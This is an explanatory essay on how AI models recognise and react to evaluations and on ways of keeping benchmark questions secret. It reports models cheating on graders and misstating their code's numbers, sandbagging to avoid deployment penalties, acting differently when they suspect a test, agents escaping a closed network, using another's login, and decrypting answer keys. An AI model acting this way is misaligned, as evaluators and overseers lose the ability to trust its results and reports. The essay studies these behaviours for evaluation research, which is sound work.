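If the model guesses correctly what the test is for in half the runs and wrongly in the other half, the success rate stays the same, even though the sentence changed the odds in every run. If it guesses correctly in 70% of runs and wrongly in 30%, the success rate rises by eight points. The share of correct guesses probably differs between tests, which may be why the cue worked on DoomArena. An agent that knows it is in a test and finds an out-of-place command on a web page can easily guess what the test is for, but this is harder to guess from a restriction in the middle of a long task.

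Telling an agent that a test measures whether it obeys restrictions also, in effect, instructs it to obey them. An objective that the agent guesses for itself, perhaps without much confidence, may affect it less.

### One sentence in a honeypot

A honeypot is a task that contains a planted opportunity to misbehave. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a honeypot in which models often cheated and put one sentence at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The table gives the share of runs in which each model took the shortcut:

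| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |

The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four fifths and hardly changed its predecessor's. Since the task was otherwise the same, the sentence must have caused the drop, unless the drop was due to chance.

It is less clear that cheating fell because Fable 5.2 believed it was being tested. The sentence also reveals that the benchmark measures behaviour, which comes close to stating the objective. The result therefore fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that stating the objective matters and merely mentioning an evaluation does not. To separate the two explanations, researchers could run the same honeypot with a sentence saying that the benchmark measures programming skill. If cheating fell just as much, mentioning a benchmark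 would be enough to cause the drop.

peralice describes the work as a couple of days' research and "very tentative". Because the runs are expensive, the experiment used only one of the prompt changes from an earlier post, the one that seemed most telling. The sentence is also far more obvious than the clues a model normally has, and unlike the prompts it is used to. The post originally had "Very, Very Paranoid" in its title. After a comment from Tim Hua, who had worked on a related experiment, peralice changed the title and was no longer sure that the description was true.

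Other results in the post suggest that Fable 5.2 has improved mainly on honeypots. On an unfinished benchmark from peralice's group, Goodhart Labs, it cheated in about 10% of runs on average, and almost never in most environments. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30% of runs. In the few cases that the graders flagged, the numbers in Fable 5.2's code differed from the ones it had reported by enough to change what the solution did. These cases looked at first like false alarms because its account of the solution sounded honest.

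peralice then tried a task from TerminalBench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, that had exploitable flaws nobody had planted as bait. Fable 5.2 cheated on it. It moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the scorer timed, and tuned its solution to the test data. By peralice's estimate, it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. A low cheating rate on honeypots may therefore be a poor guide to what the model does when a scorer is faulty by accident.

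### Editing the written reasoning

A model can also conclude on its own that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research studied the effect of this belief by editing models' chains of thought. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed reasoning about being evaluated and less common when they inserted it.

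This is much better evidence than comparing transcripts that happen to contain such remarks with transcripts that don't. The researchers changed the reasoning themselves, so the crudeness of a scenario can't explain the result, and the effect appeared in both directions.

The edits may still have changed more than one belief. OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote "This looks like a test of alignment", which refers to the test's objective as well as the test itself. Removing this sentence also removes the model's reason to think that honesty is what counts. The experiment is therefore compatible with the later finding that telling agents about an evaluation but not its purpose makes no significant difference.

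A model may also keep believing a deleted sentence, since the belief may remain in its activations, and the experiment would then understate the effect. Inserting a sentence can overstate the effect, because the model may follow up on a thought it would never have had unprompted.

The finding made another result from the same project harder to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo Research had trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini to read a set of principles against scheming and reason about them before acting. Across 26 evaluations, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a 30-fold reduction. But the training also made the models more aware of being tested, which by itself reduces covert actions.

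In conversations chosen to represent real use of ChatGPT, the same kind of training roughly halved deception, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI did not fully understand why the improvement was so much smaller, but named awareness of being evaluated as one possible reason. The two reductions are not directly comparable, because these conversations also contained simpler kinds of deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, and OpenAI measured deception differently there.

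### Altering the internal signal

Editing the chain of thought can't reach a belief that the model never writes down. Steering can, at least in principle. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations that is associated with tests, and add a multiple of it while the model is working:

steered activation = original activation + α × m × v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the typical size of the model's activations, so the push is in proportion to them. The number α sets how strong the push is, and its sign determines whether the push is towards "test" or away from it.

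Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with "fake or suspicious content" and with "rationalism and AI safety", according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. These patterns had grown stronger during training, and they became active when the model read a series of emails designed to lure it into blackmail. With the patterns suppressed, the model remarked on tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic examined the effects in honeypots and in longer, multi-turn audits.

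This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in some tests partly because it had recognised them. But a model that is less able to notice that something is fake or suspicious may become less careful in general, and might then do worse in a real office too, where some emails really are suspicious.

In a later model, Anthropic suppressed several directions associated with tests and, for comparison, some random ones. Suppressing one of the test-related directions, which separates tests from ordinary conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced the model's remarks about testing. Suppressing the other directions, including the random ones, had much smaller effects. Disturbing the model therefore doesn't by itself explain the increase, though the direction with the larger effect may represent more than a belief about testing.

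Strong steering can also damage a model. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of strength and layer, which they left out of their averages. The effect of steering also differed between models. Another model rated each response for awareness of being tested, from 0 (none) to 3 (the tested model adapts its strategy to the test). Steering towards "test" raised the average rating by up to about 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and only 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. Steering the other way made little difference because the averages were already close to zero.

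Those ratings concern what the models wrote about tests. The study did not establish whether steering made the models more or less honest, which is what an evaluator would want to know.

The Olmo developers have published versions of their models from several stages of training, which also gives a clue to where the signal comes from. Heidari and colleagues could separate tests from real chats in the activations of the base models, which had only learned to predict text. The separation improved after training on example conversations, and then stayed about the same. A model may therefore learn much of the difference between a test and a real request from ordinary text.

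### A model trained on an invented evaluator

Nobody can be certain when an ordinary model believes it is being tested, so it is hard to check whether steering has removed that belief. Hua and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by training a model to add type hints to its Python code whenever it thought it was being evaluated. Type hints label the kind of value that each part of a program expects, and adding them is harmless but conspicuous. Donnelly and colleagues later used the "§" sign for the same purpose.

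The model also learned to treat anything related to "Wood Labs", an invented evaluator, as a sign that it was being tested. It could respond to the name with type hints by combining this with the link between tests and type hints. This is a small version of what a real model would do if it recognised an evaluator's name in its files and changed its behaviour.

Hua and colleagues planted these facts by training the model on invented documents about itself. Africa, who has proposed a similar experiment, explains that such documents can give a model knowledge about the world, which it then acts on. Training it directly on examples of code with type hints would be more likely to teach it a habit. A model that had merely learned to produce type hints after the words "Wood Labs" would be of little use in an experiment about beliefs.

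Researchers can tell from the code such a model writes whether it is acting as if in a test. Hua and colleagues' main result was that steering could make the model act as if it were deployed. They had also trained it to resist claims that it was deployed, because otherwise a developer could get the same effect by telling it that it was talking to a real user.

A follow-up, *Some short prompts can still trick an eval-aware model organism*, found short prompts that changed the model's behaviour despite this training. Its author concluded that this does not invalidate the steering result, but makes the model slightly less useful for comparing ways to suppress test awareness. Success with steering is less impressive if a short prompt is enough to change the model's behaviour.

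The experiment shows that a model's belief about who is testing it can change its behaviour. It doesn't show how common this is, because the researchers trained the model to respond this way.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the 43%

Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, activations appeared to link awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. cheema notes that the figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%.

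cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, neither the direction of the effect nor its size. The model might have been more honest because it suspected a test, or have played along with a harmful request because it thought nothing was real. It might also have made a choice that hardly mattered to the outcome.

How reassuring the audit is depends heavily on the size of this effect. Suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of transcripts. If awareness prevented misconduct in a quarter of the 43%, the rate without awareness would have been about 13% (2 + 43/4). If it prevented misconduct in only one in a hundred of the 43%, the rate would have been about 2.4%.

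The 43% also depends on a judge's interpretation of the activations. Nobody reran the scenarios with the awareness removed, so the model might have made the same choices without it.

In the honeypot experiment, a sentence about a benchmark made the model cheat less. This is some evidence about the direction of the effect for both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, because they are the same underlying model, although Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But one environment with an artificially obvious cue can't provide the missing estimate for a whole audit.

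A model can often recognise tests without changing its behaviour much. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models and could apparently tell most evaluations from real use internally, but that this had "shown only modest behavioral effects" so far. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude can point out that it may be in a test but should behave the same whether or not it is. cheema calls this evaluation invariance. Evaluators could trust the results of a model with this property, however good it became at recognising tests.

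### Metagaming

A model can adapt to a grader without deciding whether it is in a test. "Metagaming" is a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. OpenAI gives the example of a version of o3 that was instructed not to use code for intermediate calculations. The model considered that nobody might notice if it did, but decided to comply because someone could inspect the conversation and see the code. It could reason this way in training, in a test or in real use.

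Metagaming increased while o3 was being trained to improve its abilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no such tests. On tests of engineering ability, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming more broadly still increased. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) also cites the rise to 20.6%, though the summary of the talk attributes the low starting figure to Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI has since seen metagaming increase while training newer models.

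In a scenario where the model has to decide whether to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase. More likely, thinking about how a task is graded helps a model score well, and training on scores therefore strengthens that kind of thinking.

The increase also depended on the model's incentives. In one scenario, o3 learned that a score above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. OpenAI also ran a version in which a score below the threshold would prevent deployment. Both versions included a statement that the model was in an evaluation, but remarks about being evaluated increased significantly over training only in the first. A count of such remarks can therefore reflect the incentives in a scenario as well as the model's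 ability to recognise an evaluation.

More metagaming did not consistently lead to better or worse behaviour. In a scenario about a survey on the model's future powers, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Larger changes occurred between the end of this training and o3's release:

| Scenario | Metagaming, before → at release | Misaligned actions, before → at release |
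|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid a penalty | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Metagaming and misaligned actions both fell in one scenario and both rose in the other. This doesn't show that one caused the other, because o3 went through other training in between, including safety training. In the log scenario, the model may have learned to be honest for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these apart.

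If a model behaves well mainly because it expects oversight, its behaviour in real use will depend on whether it expects oversight there. For example, it might conclude that a customer with strict privacy rules keeps few records, and so behave worse for that customer than for others.

### Why models guess the wrong objective

Tests of conduct usually hide their purpose. If the evaluator wants to know whether an agent respects a restriction, the instructions will describe some other task, such as finding the year a printer moved. An agent that tries to work out what the test measures then has better evidence that it measures performance on that task than that it measures respect for the restriction.

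Training also gives models a strong expectation about what tests reward. In most of the tasks they practise on to improve their abilities, they score well by finishing the task as instructed. OpenAI describes how a model could correctly recognise an alignment test where it should refuse dangerous instructions, yet still conclude that the test rewards following instructions. That model would do worse than one that refused without thinking about the test.

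In the survey scenario, the model first answers privately and then has to give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which denies upgrades to models whose answers seem too power-seeking. An honest model would give the board its private answers unchanged. The version of o3 from late in capability training instead reasoned about which answers would earn it the grade "CORRECT". As training went on, it considered a wider range of ideas about what the scenario rewarded, and it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably.

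Further training does not necessarily correct such mistakes. If a model fails an alignment exercise because it misjudged what the exercise rewards, it can improve by adjusting its guess about the reward. OpenAI suggests this may be easier than learning to act from the intended principles. The model then passes that exercise but may guess wrong again in the next one.

Google DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini contrived scenarios and found that when it reasoned that a situation was artificial, this sometimes made it more likely to take the undesired action. This typically happened when it wrongly took the situation for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences.

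## Keeping test sets secret

Evaluators have little control over what a model comes to believe about a test, but they can decide who gets its questions and answers. They have to keep these from four parties:

| Party | How it could get the ferry question | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A training crawler, which collects web pages for training data | Copies the GazetteQA file or a forum post about it | Later models learn the answer |
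| A browsing agent | Finds the same pages while taking the test | The agent submits the answer it found |
| The company whose model takes the test | Receives the question through its own service | The question gets into the company's training data |
| People who repost questions | Copy it to a forum, exam site or code repository | Crawlers and agents find the copy |

Evaluators can easily overlook the risk of leaking a test to the company whose model they are testing. Some models run only on their maker's computers, so testing one means sending the maker every question. *TRUCE* (2024) warns that the company could then use the questions to improve its model. Even a company that wants to keep the questions out of its training data may find them hard to identify.

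Reposting questions does more damage the longer a test has been public. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the older medical benchmarks showed the strongest signs of leakage, probably because people had been copying them to exam-preparation sites and forums for years.

### Canary strings

A canary string works only if developers choose to filter by it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022. The same string was meant to appear in every task file and every discussion of the benchmark, so that developers could filter out both without knowing any of the questions. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canaries, so that a filter for the old string would catch them too.

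Several models can recite the canary string. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4 reproduced it, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody could guess such a string, so it must have been in these models' training data. The models may not have trained on the tasks themselves, because blog posts about AI testing also contain the string. The evidence that a model trained on the tasks is stronger for GPT-4's base version, which perfectly recalled large portions of code from four of 19 tasks. One of the four was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the first of the ARC-AGI benchmarks.

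Google removes text that contains benchmark questions instead of filtering by canary strings. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* considers this weaker, because Google has to think of each benchmark in advance. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it catches copies that lack the string. Each method misses text that the other catches, and the commenter would use both. A forum post that answers the ferry question without quoting it or including a canary would get past both.

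Canaries offer no protection during a test, because an agent can read a page with a canary like any other page. A canary may even help the agent, which can search for the unique string to find the benchmark's files. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, every item has a canary that includes the benchmark's name. If a harness passed the whole item to a model, the model could tell from the canary which test it was taking.

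### Encryption with a public key or a withheld one

Suppose GazetteQA's makers add 3 to each digit of an answer before publishing it, keeping only the last digit of each sum, so that "1911" becomes "4244". A crawler copies "4244" but does not run the program that would restore the answer, so a model trained on the copied text learns nothing useful about the printer.

GazetteQA's public code has to include that program so that other researchers can score their models. An agent that can read code finds the instruction to subtract 3, applies it to the file and gets "1911". Real encryption is far harder to break, but that does not help if the key is public, as Claude Opus 4.6 showed on BrowseComp.

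Encrypting the answers still gives some protection against agents even when the key is public, because agents are less likely to come across the answers by accident. To decrypt them, an agent has to find the file and the key and run a decryption program, which makes it much easier for an auditor to see from the transcript that the agent acted deliberately. But this protection is lost if anyone posts a decrypted copy.

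Test makers can also keep agents from reading the answers by encrypting them and withholding the key. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten research questions in mathematics that they had solved but never put online. They posted the answers in encrypted form and withheld the key until 13 February 2026, about a week later. Until then, they could let agents search the whole web, because the answers had never appeared there in readable form.

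The questions were less well protected than the answers, because the mathematicians had tried them beforehand on models from Google and OpenAI. They switched off the option to share their chats for training, but knew that Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. Once the answers were public, the questions could no longer be used as a secret test.

### Gated downloads

*QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, requires users to accept conditions before they can download it. Its harness keeps the solutions encrypted on disk and decrypts them only in memory. Users who have a language model grade the answers must run that model themselves or use a service that guarantees not to train on what it receives. Otherwise, another company could train on the questions and the answer key.

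Gating stops crawlers and agents that have no account, but it does not stop an agent that gets hold of someone else's login, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. An approved user can also leak questions accidentally.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) nearly leaked questions from a gated benchmark. The researchers had been careful not to store the text of the questions, but the model repeated them in its chain of thought. When the researchers checked their files before publication, they found 5,669 matches with the questions in 198 files. They published the results derived from the files and put the files themselves behind the same gate as the benchmark. Other researchers face the same choice whenever they publish a model's reasoning on a gated benchmark.

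### Private questions and the owner's server

The owner can also keep the questions private and do all the testing. The *MedPhysBench* team uses a secret key to generate its 1,200 test questions on its evaluation platform. Developers ask the team to run their model and receive only the overall results. If questions leak, the team can generate a new set with a new key.

A developer who could make unlimited submissions could use the scores to work out the correct answers, by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, therefore tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool.

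Even if the owner never publishes the questions, the company that runs the model may see them. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* lists how many games are in each of its three sets:

| Set | Games | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize and the companies whose models it tests |
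| Fully private | 55 | A small number of trusted parties |

ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for its main leaderboard and the fully private set for competitions. Every company must agree not to retain the tasks it receives. ARC Prize calls the set semi-private because it acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway. It releases a new version of ARC-AGI roughly once a year.

This policy can leave an important model without a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its official tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no published result. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize had put "Fable-class" models at around 20%, but that figure is less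 specific than an official score for Fable 5.

ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. On ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks are easier, so a narrowing gap could mean the semi-private tasks have leaked. On ARC-AGI-3, the public games are harder, so a leak of the semi-private games should widen the gap. The comparison stops working when a model scores close to 100% on both sets.

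A secret test can still become too easy, and this may already have happened to ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1% on it. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize attributes these scores to the model's skill at working out the rules of unfamiliar games and does not suggest a leak.

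Private questions can also be too similar to public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes how a developer could have a model generate new puzzles in the style of the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. With millions of such puzzles, the model would have practised something close to every private task without seeing any of them. The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or by accident.

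Its evidence comes from official tests of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles are grids of numbers, which ARC-AGI displays to people as colours. The prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the benchmark's colour code. This is strong evidence that Gemini had learned about ARC-AGI in training, but not that anyone had trained it on generated puzzles.

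The same method may work on *MedPhysBench*, because a new key produces new questions of the same kinds. A developer with access to the question generators could produce as much practice material as it liked.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

ARC Prize gives its sponsors no special access to its hidden tasks. The research group Epoch AI made a different arrangement for FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems announced in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, and Epoch AI could not disclose this without OpenAI's permission. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them.

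After this became public and contributors complained, Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owns all 300 problems and can see the solutions to all but 50, for which it receives only the questions. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train on the material.

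The 50 problems are a useful but limited check. A model that had memorised solutions should do better on the other 250. But for a model that gets about half of the problems right, a difference of up to about 15 percentage points could be chance. The check would also miss subtler uses of the problems. For example, a company could use them to choose between versions of a model, or to decide which kinds of mathematics the model should practise, without training on any of them.

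OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes the version released in June 2026. On that version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three levels of difficulty and 88% on the hardest, Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of that model, reports a Tier 4 score of 98%, or all but one of the problems. Anthropic does not have OpenAI's access, so Fable 5's results are good evidence that a model can score very high without it, but they don't establish whether the access helped OpenAI's models.

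### Newly written questions

Keeping old questions secret does not stop a model from answering them with knowledge it already has. *LiveBrowseComp*, released in May 2026, therefore asks about recent facts. Its writers started with records from six regularly updated sources, covering subjects such as earthquakes, films and software flaws. They left out well-known events because a model can learn about these within days through further training. Reviewers then searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped questions that did not depend on new information.

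In the team's experiments on older benchmarks, agents did badly once they could no longer find support for their own guesses. Even when agents found helpful documents, they used fewer than a third of them. Models' rankings on older benchmarks did not reliably predict their rankings on *LiveBrowseComp*.

Scores may have dropped from BrowseComp to the new questions partly because the new questions are harder. The team removed any question that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes. But people needed similar effort on both benchmarks, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

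By December 2026, the "recent" facts in *LiveBrowseComp* were more than six months old, so newer models may have learned them in training. Agents may also find the dataset while they search, because it has been on Hugging Face since its release.

Lee and colleagues get fresh questions by entering agents in live hacking competitions, before anyone has published solutions. All the agents play as one team, but their software keeps each agent from seeing what the others have solved. It sends the organisers only the first correct answer to each challenge, which limits the effect on the competition's rankings. The agents solved 6.3% of these challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, though the live challenges may simply have been harder. Later models are also difficult to compare with these results, because solutions appear online after a competition ends.

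### Blocked websites and closed networks

If the answers are already online, an evaluator can block the sites that host them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested whether models could judge mathematical proofs that experts had already assessed in public reports. The researchers allowed web searches but blocked GitHub and the site hosting the reports. They also checked which pages the agents had visited, which is sensible because a blocklist covers only the copies an evaluator knows about. Luo and colleagues found that blocking one way to find an answer can leave another open.

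Blocking pages also doesn't stop information from leaving the test. An agent that types the ferry question into a search engine reveals it to the search company, regardless of which pages it can open afterwards. ARC Prize does not let models search the web in its official tests because this could leak its semi-private tasks.

A closed network with no internet access prevents both problems if it works, but the agents on ExploitGym got out of theirs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* requires entries to run without internet access, which also keeps the tasks from model companies. But the requirement rules out any model that runs only on its maker's servers.

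Cutting off an agent's web access also changes what a test measures. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA, the agent that Wang and colleagues studied hardly ever found published answers, yet its score fell from 40.6% to 28.5% without web search. Leaked answers can explain at most a small part of the drop, so most of the benefit of searching must have come from legitimate research.

### An answer key with random choices

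Evaluators can also design the answer key to make leaks easier to detect. *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* (Ishida et al., 2025) proposes a way to do this. Suppose the ferry question asks the model to choose at random between the year the printer moved and the year after. If the printer moved in 1911, both 1911 and 1912 are right, but GazetteQA's makers toss a coin and put only one of them in the key. Someone who reads "1912" in the key cannot tell whether the printer moved that year or the year before.

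An honest model that always finds the right year will match the key half the time on average. On n questions, its expected number of matches and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies by chance, are

expected matches = n / 2

standard deviation = √(n × ½ × ½)

With 200 questions, a model that knows every answer but hasn't seen the key should get about 100 matches, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A result of 125 matches is about 3.5 standard deviations higher. Such a model would get at least 125 matches only about once in 4,000 attempts, so a model that gets 125 has probably seen at least part of the key.

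We can also estimate how much of the key the model has seen. If it copies the key on k of the 200 questions and answers the rest honestly, we expect k + (200 − k)/2 matches. For example, if it copies 50 answers, a quarter of the key, we expect 125 matches.

The method misses leaks in weaker models. Suppose another model has also memorised 50 entries in the key but finds the right year for only 40% of the other questions. We expect it to match the key on 50 + 150 × 0.4 × ½ = 80 questions, which is well below 100, so the method doesn't flag it. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model has memorised none of the key.

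You also can't tell from a high score whether the model memorised the key in training or found it during the test. The makers have to choose truly at random, because if they tended to pick the earlier year, a model could learn or guess this and score above 50% without cheating.

Random keys also make scores noisier. Suppose two honest models find the right year 70% and 80% of the time. With random keys, their expected scores are 35% and 40%, and we need about five times as many questions to tell them apart equally well.

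### What secrecy costs

When a test is secret, outsiders can't look for mistakes in it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version released a month later corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Experts had vetted the problems, but these errors had gone uncorrected for more than a year. Only 12 of the remaining problems are public.

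The corrections raised all the models' scores but left their rankings similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The errors had therefore made the models look less capable than they were, but had distorted comparisons between them less.

Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its errors. SWE-bench Verified had been public for about 18 months when OpenAI reviewed it and reported the faulty tasks. But anyone could have done that review, whereas only people with access could review FrontierMath.

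With a secret test, readers have to trust the owner to have written sound questions, kept them from every developer and tested each model in the same way. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in several languages, keeps its questions private. It argues that readers can still trust the scores because its makers compared the grading models with professional annotators. The comparison is evidence that the grading is reliable, but not that each question is sound. The makers plan to publish sample questions, but none that were ever in the test, so readers could not check the scored questions for mistakes.

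Test owners can let outsiders check some of what they do. *MedPhysBench* published a cryptographic fingerprint of its test questions, which nobody can use to reconstruct them. Any change to the questions would change the fingerprint, so the team can't quietly replace questions after seeing the results. The fingerprint isn't evidence that the questions were right to begin with. ARC Prize has outside academics review its methods, but they don't check every result.

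Another option is to keep a test secret only until it is over. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished mathematics problems between 28 May and 1 June 2026. They ran the systems on cloud machines they controlled. On 10 June, they published the problems, human and AI solutions, referees' reports and logs so anyone could check their work. The model companies still received the questions, but the questions only had to stay secret for a short time.

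This took a lot of work for ten problems that nobody can use as a secret test again. The organisers recruited 30 expert referees, and the authors had to keep their solutions offline. Secrecy also limited the preliminary checks, because the authors tried the problems only on models whose providers would not retain the problems. That excluded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the systems to be tested, so the organisers could not find out in advance how difficult the problems were for it.

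### Why a secret test is still recognisable

A model can still recognise a task as a test when the answers are secret. Even a GazetteQA question that nobody outside the library group has seen would identify a printer only indirectly, through a ferry captain, an engineer and a beekeeper, and a model could recognise that structure. Gemini's use of ARC-AGI's colour code shows how much a model can infer from the format alone.

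Some defences give models further clues that they are being tested. An agent that finds it has no internet access may suspect a test, and few real users ask a model to choose at random between giving the correct year and the year after it.

Later models also learn about a benchmark from published accounts of it. Its makers can hardly avoid publishing these, because readers can't make sense of a score without knowing what the tasks are like and how they are graded.

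Benchmark makers can withhold some details. For example, ARC Prize does not publish its informal names for the ARC-AGI-3 games, because the names might give away the goals. Makers could also put a canary string in everything they write about a benchmark, as BIG-bench's makers intended. But this works only if developers filter out text that contains the string, and journalists are unlikely to include it. Models are therefore least likely to recognise a new benchmark if their training ended before anyone wrote about it and they can't search the web during the test.
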